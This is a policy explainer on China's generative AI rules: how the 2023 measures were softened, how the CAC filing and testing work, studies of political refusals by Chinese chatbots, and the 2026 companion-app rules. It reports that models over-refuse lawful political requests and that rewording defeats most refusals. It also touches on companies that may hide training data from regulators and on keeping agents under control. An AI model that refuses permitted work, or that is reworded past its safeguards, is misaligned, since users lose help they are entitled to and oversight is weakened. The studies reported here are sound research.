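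Since May 2026 the CAC has also pushed platforms to label staged short videos, whether or not they were made with AI. By July platforms had added or corrected labels about 1.28 million times. The CAC's July notice lists accounts that were barred from posting or closed over unlabelled sketches. Some showed a single father delivering food with his child in tow, and others brides quarrelling with their mothers-in-law. The CAC objected that the delivery videos played on sadness and misled the public, and that the family rows stirred up social anxiety. A label can keep viewers from being misled by telling them that the father is an actor, but it does little about anxiety, which a true story can stir up just as well.

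## Why was the 2023 generative AI regulation softened before it took effect?

The regulation was most likely softened because companies and scholars had shown parts of the draft to be unworkable, at a time when China's leaders were worried about a weak economy and about falling behind the United States in AI. The CAC published a strict draft in April 2023. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, followed in July and took effect on 15 August. It was much milder on companies but kept nearly all the political controls on content.

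According to Sheehan, CAC officials found their existing deepfake rules insufficient for chatbots because labels do little about the problems of machine-written text and the rules did not cover systems that run offline. The authorities were also keeping ChatGPT out. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that by February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it.

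The CAC released its draft on 11 April and took comments until 10 May. According to the official Chinese text of the Measures, a CAC meeting adopted them on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed, and six other agencies agreed to them. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three months from draft to final text unusually quick.

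### The two texts side by side

The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: no express exemption for research or internal use | Art. 2: expressly exempts research, development and use that involve no service to the mainland public |
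| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: every public service, before launch | Art. 17: only services with public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities |
| Training data | Art. 7: providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Art. 7: providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Art. 4: must be true and accurate | Art. 4: providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
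| Correcting a model | Art. 15: filter bad content and prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Art. 14: promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Profiling of users | Art. 11: banned | No express ban |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Art. 20: warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warnings, then suspension; no fine |
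| Support for development | Art. 3: one sentence backing domestic innovation | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: "tolerant and cautious" regulation, shared computing power, public training data |
| Services from abroad | No separate article | Art. 20: the CAC can have them blocked |
| Political content | Art. 4: core socialist values and a list of banned content | Art. 4: the same values and a revised list, for users as well as providers |
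| Issued by | CAC | CAC and the agencies for planning, education, science, industry, police and broadcasting |

The change to the accuracy requirement mattered most to chatbot developers. Language models write by predicting likely next words, and they sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Under the draft, a provider was in breach if its chatbot gave the wrong date for the fall of the Ming dynasty. Under the final text, the provider complies if it has taken effective measures to reduce such errors. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from judging outcomes to judging conduct.

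Dropping the three-month deadline also helped companies, since retraining a large model is expensive and may not remove the fault. But the final text added to the draft a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must also keep the records and report that. The legal scholar Li Aijun, writing in a 2023 roundtable for the news site Huanqiu, compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", in which a company that acts promptly escapes liability. Article 14 contains no such guarantee, and Article 9 still makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

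The removal of the fine is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because the sum was trivial for a large platform, as it was in the recommendation rules. Under Article 21, regulators must still turn first to laws with heavier penalties.

Ordinary users lost some protection. The final text dropped the draft's ban on profiling, and it required providers to guard only minors, rather than all users, against addiction to generated content. It also dropped the requirement to collect users' real identities, though this changed little because the deepfake rules already required identity checks.

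The final text barely softened the political clauses. Both the draft and the final text require adherence to "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Both ban content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene. The final text dropped the draft's catch-all ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", but it added bans on harming national security, the nation's interests and its image, and it bans undermining "social stability". It also kept the ban on false information, so the relaxed standard on accuracy would not protect a company whose chatbot spread a rumour that officials considered harmful.

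Article 17 narrowed the duty to file, but the duty still covers the services that worry the Party most, including general chatbots. The makers of narrow tools, such as an app that turns photographs of furniture into floor plans, gained the most from the change.

### The exemption for systems the public never sees

Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

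The Measures apply in full to a Beijing start-up that launches a general chatbot. The company must use lawfully sourced training data, keep banned content out of the chatbot's answers, sign service agreements with registered users and handle complaints. It also needs a security assessment and a filing, for which the authorities in practice test the chatbot before launch.

If an insurer in Shanghai uses a model to summarise claims for its own staff, the Measures do not apply, although the laws on personal information do. If the insurer puts the same model behind a chat window for customers, it is serving the public and loses the exemption. It is less clear whether the Measures cover the firm that supplied the model. Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported internal use and the supply of models from one organisation to another. But *SB 1047 with Socialist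 Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, relays accounts from industry insiders that officials read "public-facing" broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers.

In the third case, a laboratory trains a model more capable than anything on the market and lets only its own researchers use it. The Measures do not apply here either. They set no threshold for computing power or dangerous abilities, and they do not require the laboratory to disclose that the model exists. If its researchers used the model to find flaws in banking software, only other laws would limit what they did with the results. The laboratory would also remain exempt if it sold access abroad, as long as it did not offer the service to users in mainland China.

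A company that uses the exemption but plans a public launch later still has good reason to choose its training data carefully from the start. Article 7 sets requirements for that data, and a provider has to meet them even though the training took place before the service existed. A company that never intends to release its model has no such reason under these rules.

Some of this may have been true of the draft too. DigiChina's translation of draft Article 2 applies the rules to research, development and use, "and to the provision of services to the public", as if these were separate activities. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) calls the widely circulated translation misleading in a footnote. Sun and Zeng read the Chinese text as applying only when a service is provided to the public, which would mean the draft never covered unreleased models.

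The Chinese sentence supports them, but companies were evidently worried. Sun and Zeng themselves asked whether the draft covered a service licensed to one firm for in-house use, or an open-source model that anyone could download. The law firm Han Kun wrote in its commentary on the final text that the drafters had stated the exclusion in response to public comments, and that this greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models. It also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI for office work.

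The exemption is revealing even if it only clarified the draft, because seven agencies could have regulated the development of powerful models and instead put in writing that these rules would not do so. That choice fits rules designed to protect public opinion, since an unreleased model has no audience, but it fits badly with a concern about accidents or misuse inside a laboratory. Future rules may be broader. Sun and Zeng note that a model AI law proposed by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023 did not appear to be limited to public services.

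### Objections from companies and scholars

The best-documented explanation is that the CAC listened to criticism. Sheehan describes an unusually active debate over the draft among Chinese scholars, companies and policymakers, and several of the changes match specific objections.

Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 does this. Industry representatives and lawyers argued that nobody could guarantee the truth of training data taken from the open internet or generated by other models, and Article 7 now requires providers only to take effective measures. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to feedback from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes attached to the industry ministry.

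They say only that the feedback "appears" to have had this effect. A match between a proposal and the final wording does not prove that one caused the other, particularly where the original demand was close to impossible. CAC officials could have realized on their own that no chatbot is always accurate. The text was also adopted soon after the comment period ended, which suggests that officials had heard the main objections earlier or had never been firmly committed to the strictest clauses.

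The CAC may have expected to soften its draft. Zhang describes something similar with China's E-Commerce Law, whose first draft contained eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology firms. If regulators sometimes start with a demanding draft to find out what companies can bear, the differences between the draft and final AI rules overstate how far policy moved in three months. A later draft on AI companions met similar resistance. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, who thought the duties very heavy and expected AI companies to object together.

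### A weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT

Companies had objected to Chinese internet rules before, often without success. Zhang argues that they had more leverage in 2023 because the state needed private investment. A campaign against large technology firms between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than US$1 trillion. The economic recovery after the pandemic was disappointing, venture capitalists were reluctant to invest, and youth unemployment had more than doubled in four years, to over 20% in June 2023.

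Zhang dates the slump from early 2023, before the CAC adopted the final text in May. In September 2023, after complaints from companies and investors, the CAC also proposed exempting most business transfers of data abroad from security assessments. That proposal had nothing to do with chatbots, which suggests that the CAC was under general pressure to help business. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise places the Measures in a period, from 2022 to early 2025, when China loosened restrictions to boost growth.

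Fear of falling behind gave officials a reason to favour AI in particular. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI, and ChatGPT appeared the following month. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls these "dual shocks" and says Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening at home, five years after the government published its plan for AI leadership. In the abstract of a seminar at RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, Sheehan linked the relaxed rules to this fear, the economic downturn and competition between states.

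On 28 April 2023, while the CAC was revising the draft, the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body after its Standing Committee, also called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), an environment that encouraged innovation, and attention to risk. In an official Q&A on the Measures, the authorities quoted this line, attributed it to Xi and listed carrying out his instructions as the first reason for issuing the rules.

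Chinese officials routinely credit Xi, so the Q&A does not show that he asked for any particular change, but it does qualify Sheehan's earlier observation that state media had not linked Xi to the AI rules. The Politburo's statement came 17 days after the draft and 25 days before the CAC adopted the final version, so an official who wanted to defend the three-month deadline would have had to do so just after the Party's leaders had asked for more innovation.

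Supporters of lighter rules also presented growth as a form of security. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan names as a notable voice in the debate, published an article on the new Measures under the headline that failing to develop is the greatest *bu anquan*, or lack of safety and security. Officials cite *anquan* to justify controls on AI, so the same term could be used to argue for removing them.

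### Rivalry between agencies

The CAC wrote the draft alone but issued the final text with six other bodies. Zhang sees the final text as a compromise after intense negotiations, in which officials who wanted to develop AI gained an advantage over those who wanted tight control.

Which agencies signed is stronger evidence of this than how many did, because the CAC usually adds co-signatories to its final AI rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, which both promote AI, signed the final Measures but had not signed the recommendation or deepfake rules. The industry ministry, which also promotes AI, had signed both earlier sets of rules. Unlike the draft, the final Measures also cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees, as a legal basis. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, reads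 this addition as a sign that decision-makers wanted to avoid stifling innovation.

Even so, the evidence is indirect. Nobody outside the agencies has shown who asked for which change, and the official record does not show whether the six other bodies altered the text after the CAC adopted it in May. Rivalry is also hard to separate from lobbying, because institutes attached to the industry ministry commented on the draft. The changes probably had several causes. Companies and scholars identified the troublesome clauses, and the economy and ChatGPT made ministries that favoured growth more persuasive than they would have been in 2021.

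### A helping hand for industry?

Angela Huyue Zhang has made the fullest case that the Measures favour companies, including in her article *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*. Her longer paper draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory of the "expressive" powers of law. McAdams argues that a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, because people learn from it what to expect and can use it to coordinate.

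Zhang thinks this matters especially in China, where regulators and judges answer to superiors and watch closely for changes in policy. The Measures mostly repeat existing duties and leave difficult questions open, such as when using training data infringes copyright. In Zhang's view, they matter in practice because they signal that the state wants AI to grow. Investors conclude that the crackdown on technology firms is over, and officials conclude that strict enforcement will not please their superiors.

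Zhang's evidence comes largely from events after the Measures took effect. About two weeks later, on 31 August 2023, 11 firms received approval to offer their models to the public. More than 40 models and applications had approval by January 2024. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to a picture a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, reasoning that he had put creative effort into his prompts and settings. The presiding judge said in an interview that such protection would encourage people to use AI for creative work. Zhang also found no case in which the authorities had used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI firm liable for an infringement.

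She expects this leniency to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals but to slow action on safety. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to impose strict rules until the harm is obvious and may be too late to undo.

Zhang argues that the rules are relatively lenient, but she accepts that the state keeps strict control over information. Her critics disagree with her mainly about how heavily that control burdens companies, and most sharply about filing. Zhang wrote, based on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in December 2023, that many firms now only had to register with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch. Sheehan concluded that regulators treated filing much like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

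Bit Wise examined the question by reading Chinese documents and interviewing lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two parallel filings. The ordinary algorithm filing was largely a formality, but public generative AI services usually faced a second one, in which officials or their contractors could test the model and delay its launch until they were satisfied. The lawyers whom Zhang interviewed may have been describing the ordinary filing, or the practice may have changed between the two sets of interviews. The later and more detailed account supports Sheehan, although Bit Wise warns that sources contradicted one another and that procedures kept changing.

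The content duties are also harder to meet than their brief wording suggests. A newspaper can check an article before publication, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and users can keep rephrasing a forbidden question. People in China's technology industry joked that they had to teach machines how not to speak as well as how to speak. The final text no longer required companies to guarantee that every answer was true, but they still had to prevent subversive ones.

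Zhang's argument is therefore strongest on copyright, profiling and other matters where leniency does the Party little harm. It is weaker for firms whose main product is a public chatbot, because they cannot earn anything from Chinese consumers until the CAC accepts their filing. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may sell to businesses instead, or launch abroad while they wait.

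## What must a chatbot pass before the public may use it?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it against a list of 31 risks, send the test materials to the internet regulator and let officials question the model themselves. Officials can delay the launch until the answers satisfy them. Apps that run on a model that has passed this process need only a lighter registration. Article 17 of the Interim Measures calls only for a security assessment and the same algorithm filing that news feeds go through. Officials added the other steps in practice.

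### How one filing became two

The CAC kept the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely paperwork, and added a stricter one for generative AI. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in spring 2024 called this a "dual registration system". A company usually completes the ordinary filing first, and many products need nothing more. A chatbot or image generator open to the public generally has to complete the stricter filing too.

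The CAC did little to announce the change. In 2024 it did not use the lawyers' name for the second filing. The main visible sign was that approved services appeared in lists from provincial offices instead of on the algorithm registry's website. In the summer of 2023 officials had fallen back on a 2018 assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow later.

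### From documents to launch

A start-up in Hangzhou, for example, files its chatbot's algorithm and then sends the authorities a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, the keywords it blocks and the questions it used to test the model. It also sets up accounts so that the provincial internet office can try the chatbot before the public can.

Officials then put their own questions to the chatbot, or have an outside agency do it. The CAC does not publish the questions, but the insiders Bit Wise spoke to all said content would be the main concern. PC Gamer's *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators* cites a Financial Times report of officials checking models from ByteDance and Alibaba for core socialist values, so lawyers are not the only source of evidence for these tests.

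If the chatbot lists Taiwan among the world's countries, for example, the start-up has to correct it, probably by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. Officials then test the model again, and there can be several rounds. Correcting one answer can make others worse, so a careful company would rerun its own tests after each correction.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether companies start the second filing themselves or wait for the CAC to ask, and on whether provincial offices run tests or only forward documents to the central CAC. Practice may differ between provinces. It also kept changing, so one company's experience in 2024 was a poor guide to what the next company would face.

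After approval, the CAC adds the service to its public list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in the product. Officials and companies seem to stay in contact after launch, much as regulators do with social media platforms.

The lighter registration is for apps and features that use a filed model, usually through an API, which lets one program use another. A travel agency that adds a trip planner running on Alibaba's Qwen would register with its local CAC office. The agency did not train the model, and the CAC has already examined Qwen. An agency that chose an unfiled foreign model could not register this way.

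For a time, it was unclear whether a company could build a public chatbot on a foreign model such as Meta's Llama. The 2024 version of the test requirements told companies that build on someone else's model to choose one filed with regulators. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the model enough. The current version no longer contains the clause.

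### What the test covers

The company's own tests follow TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document, and its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include some of the companies that take the test, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Although the standard is only recommended, its introduction links it to the filing procedure.

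The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
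| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Many countries worry about most of these risks, and even the first group includes terrorism and pornography alongside Party concerns. But the standard gives some groups more weight than others. A company must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked or suspect keywords, including 200 for each risk in the socialist values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard requires none for the other 14 risks. The main test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Companies must update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly, which lets them keep up with changes in what the authorities consider sensitive.

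Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses. One holds questions it should refuse, which need to cover only the socialist values and discrimination groups. The other holds questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail, so the company also has to teach it acceptable answers.

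### The pass marks, with a worked example

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
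| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 2025 standard has the same pass marks as the 2024 document, but moves all except the 90% mark from the main text to an appendix labelled "for reference". This makes the moved marks easier for a company to dispute, at least in theory.

With 1,000 sampled answers and a 90% pass mark, up to 100 answers may be unacceptable. Take a model whose answers are acceptable 88% of the time. On average it will give 120 bad answers, so it passes only if it happens to give at least 20 fewer than that. If X is the number of bad answers and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of passing is

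P(X ≤ 100) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(1000 − k), for k from 0 to 100

which comes to about 3%. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% passes slightly more than half the time, and one with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time. A sample of 1,000 is therefore large enough to catch most models that fall even slightly short.

The test is much worse at catching a model that fails on a single subject, because the 90% mark applies to all 31 risks together. A company's bank of 2,000 questions may have as few as 50 on separatism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model could get every one wrong and still pass comfortably. Officials would be very unlikely to accept a chatbot that endorsed Tibetan independence in every answer on the subject, so the questions they ask it themselves probably matter more than the company's score.

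Provincial offices also seem to expect more than the written minimum. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, reports that the technology company NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits when clients are cautious, and it gave this advice while the standard was still a draft. But NetEase also reported that provincial offices often demanded higher scores, which fits what the lawyers said about repeated rounds.

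The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other software changes it, so a company has to adjust the model through its choice of training data or fine-tuning, rather than only adding a word filter. Those adjustments remain if someone later downloads the model and runs it without the filter.

It is hard to know how honestly companies carry out all this. They may hire an outside agency for the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically none do. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models. Cheating is presumably easier with training data, which officials see only through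 documents, than with the chatbot's answers, which they can check by asking it questions.

### Is it a registration or a licence?

Zhang sees the procedure for chatbots as closer to registration, in which a company tells the state what it is doing and carries on. Sheehan sees it as closer to licensing, in which the company has to wait for consent.

For the models themselves, the lawyers' evidence favours Sheehan's view, because officials can keep a model offline until they are satisfied. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may have to repeat this process for a long time. A start-up still waiting after a year can't offer its model to the public, just as if it had been formally rejected, and it may have no decision to appeal against.

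Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration, which local offices handle and which applies when a company relies on a model that has already passed. The CAC had reason to create a lighter procedure. One lawyer said in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering keeping the full procedure for riskier models. That August, the agency's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and lower companies' costs.

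The system now looks like licensing for public models and registration for the apps that run on them. But the interviews are more than two years old, and the full procedure may have become quicker or more predictable since.

### 1,245 filings and no published failures

The number of approved services has grown quickly. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024. The November 2025 figures below come from CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, and the latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

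| Date | Services filed, in total | Lighter registrations, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 40 | not given |
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings roughly doubled in the last year of the table, and lighter registrations tripled. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 new services, and local offices registered 224 apps and features. Three of the 133 run on the user's phone, and one is a human-like companion.

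These totals show that Chinese companies have launched many products despite the procedure. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it is to pass, how many companies gave up, how many rounds the others needed or how long they waited. The technology news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest did not necessarily fail, since research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

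### What the models refuse to discuss

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and generally asked each one 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

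The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions about politics. Some answers were false instead of missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

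Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models in the study date from 2023, and only ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM was also developed at a university, and one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu also cite more direct evidence. In a report on a 2025 campaign, the CAC credited companies including the security firm 360 with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. At least some companies, then, changed their systems under pressure from the regulator.

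Newer models show a similar pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

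The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (60% against 33%). Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 54% of those for organising and 24% of those for opinions. The pattern fits the concern with social mobilisation in the legal test for filing. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, although three of the four, when asked to classify such requests, nearly always classified them correctly as involving no organising.

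When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided requests without openly refusing them, which they did in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. A study that counted only refusals would therefore miss some of the control that Chinese users experience.

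Chinese regulation does not explain all of this caution. The American models in the same study refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Neither model has to pass a CAC test, so a likelier explanation is their training data. Much of the Chinese text online has been filtered by censors or comes from state media. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also finds that models from Chinese companies refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but notes that models sometimes decline because they do not recognise the name.

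### Hosted services and downloadable models

Many Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and run. A downloaded model still reflects its training, but it doesn't include the filters that the company runs on its own servers.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured those filters in March 2025. They asked five hosted services 80 sensitive questions, five times each, and examined the data passing between the service and the browser. In simplified Chinese, Baidu's filters blocked 76% of the questions at least once, Kimi's 49%, DeepSeek's 38%, Qwen's 30% and Doubao's 6%. The study did not count refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low figure doesn't show that it answers sensitive questions freely.

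Some filters blocked the question before the model could answer, and most of these worked every time. Others removed the answer while the model was writing it, and these worked inconsistently. In one case, a user who asked Qwen who led China saw only a content warning, although the server had already sent the browser a full answer naming Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's filters removed the answer to the same question in at least four of five attempts.

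The 2025 standard doesn't require blocking such a simple question, and a refusal would count against a model if the question were in the bank of questions it should answer. Companies probably accept this because a forbidden answer could harm them far more than an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the refusals of ordinary criticism, though their data can't confirm it.

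Without the filters, some models answer more freely. In early 2024 Yu compared downloadable versions on Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models, with versions on Chinese platforms. Qwen's answer on Hugging Face defended the right to mock national leaders, while its answer on a Chinese platform was that this depended on the political system. DeepSeek's answers followed the Party's line on both types of platform. The comparison covered only a few questions, and the models sometimes gave contradictory answers when asked the same question twice.

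Further training can remove censorship that remains in a downloaded model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's downloadable models generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that developers had created from it generated the answer that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

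A chatbot's answers can also depend on the language of the question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, matched about 26% of a set of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Tuning a model mainly to pass a Chinese-language test would produce this pattern, but so would training it on Chinese state media.

### How the same models handle dangerous requests

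The standard has no separate category for help with weapons or hacking. An answer that gives such help could still fail as promotion of terrorism or violence, or as a danger to someone's health. The 2024 document advised companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice.

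In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that reported censorship and security shortcomings. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as the American models tested. They were also far more vulnerable to jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to stay ahead. It also tested only three models from one Chinese company, so the results may not hold for other Chinese models.

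Liu and colleagues found less of a contrast when they made harmful requests openly. They compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests. With only eight models, this difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they excluded the two most permissive American models. This evidence does not clearly show that Chinese models neglect other dangers in favour of politics when the request is open.

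The political refusals were also weak against disguised requests. In English, rewording overcame about three-quarters of the Chinese models' initial refusals. This fits the way companies test. Bit Wise pointed out that under the draft standard, the company asks a question and scores the answer, and nobody tries to persuade the model to change it. The final standard keeps this method, though it also requires companies to monitor users' input for attacks and suspend people who keep entering forbidden content. These protections work only on the company's own service, so someone who downloads the model can keep trying.

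## Does "controllable" mean obedient to the Party or under human control?

"Controllable" means both, but Chinese law enforces obedience to the Party much more strictly than human control. A chatbot can pass the filing tests by giving acceptable answers, and the tests measure little about what the model would do with access to a bank account or a server. The law requires companies to control what AI says and, since July 2026, how companion apps affect their users. Human control over the system itself, meaning people's ability to direct, correct and stop it, appears mainly in advisory documents and statements by Xi Jinping.

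The official phrase is *anquan kekong*, "secure (or safe) and controllable". It doesn't specify who controls what. Officials also use a similar phrase, *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"), for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Xinhua reported that Beijing's city government used it in October 2026 for the protocols that connect AI agents. This second phrase concerns control over supply chains and has little to do with how an AI system behaves.

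### One phrase, three kinds of control

An AI assistant on one Chinese phone can book a taxi. According to Xinhua, the user says when to go home, and the assistant opens a ride-hailing service and picks the car and route by itself. An official who wanted this assistant to be controllable could mean any of three things:

- It says nothing the Party forbids. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires this of public generative AI through its clause on core socialist values.
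- It does not harm its users' minds or relationships, for example by making a lonely person dependent on it. Article 18 of the 2026 rules on human-like AI requires companies to step in when a user shows signs of dependence.
- It keeps to the permissions its user gave it and stops on command. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Regulators can punish a company that breaks the Interim Measures or the rules on human-like AI. The agent guidelines are only advice.

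Companies also use different methods for each kind of control. They control content through training and filters. To limit dependence, they can add timers, age checks and an easy way to leave. To keep control of an agent, they have to restrict what it can access, log what it does and put the off switch where the agent cannot change it. Training and filters that keep an assistant from mentioning banned subjects may not stop it from booking the wrong car and refusing to cancel the booking.

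### What the rules on companion apps add

The CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. The measures cover AI that offers the public continuing emotional contact by imitating a person's character and way of talking, such as a virtual girlfriend or an app that comforts the bereaved. Customer-service bots, work assistants and study aids are exempt.

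Article 8 bans excessive flattery, emotional manipulation, and designs that create dependence or damage users' real relationships. When a user seems dependent, the app must show a reminder that the conversation is AI-generated, and another after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The rules for children are stricter. A 15-year-old may use a companion app in a special mode with time limits, but the app may not play a romantic partner or family member. A 13-year-old also needs a parent's consent. Parents must be able to block particular characters, limit spending and see a summary of how the child uses the app.

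A company has to complete a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends the report to the provincial internet office, which reviews these reports in writing once a year. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), twice the highest fine in the recommendation rules, if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

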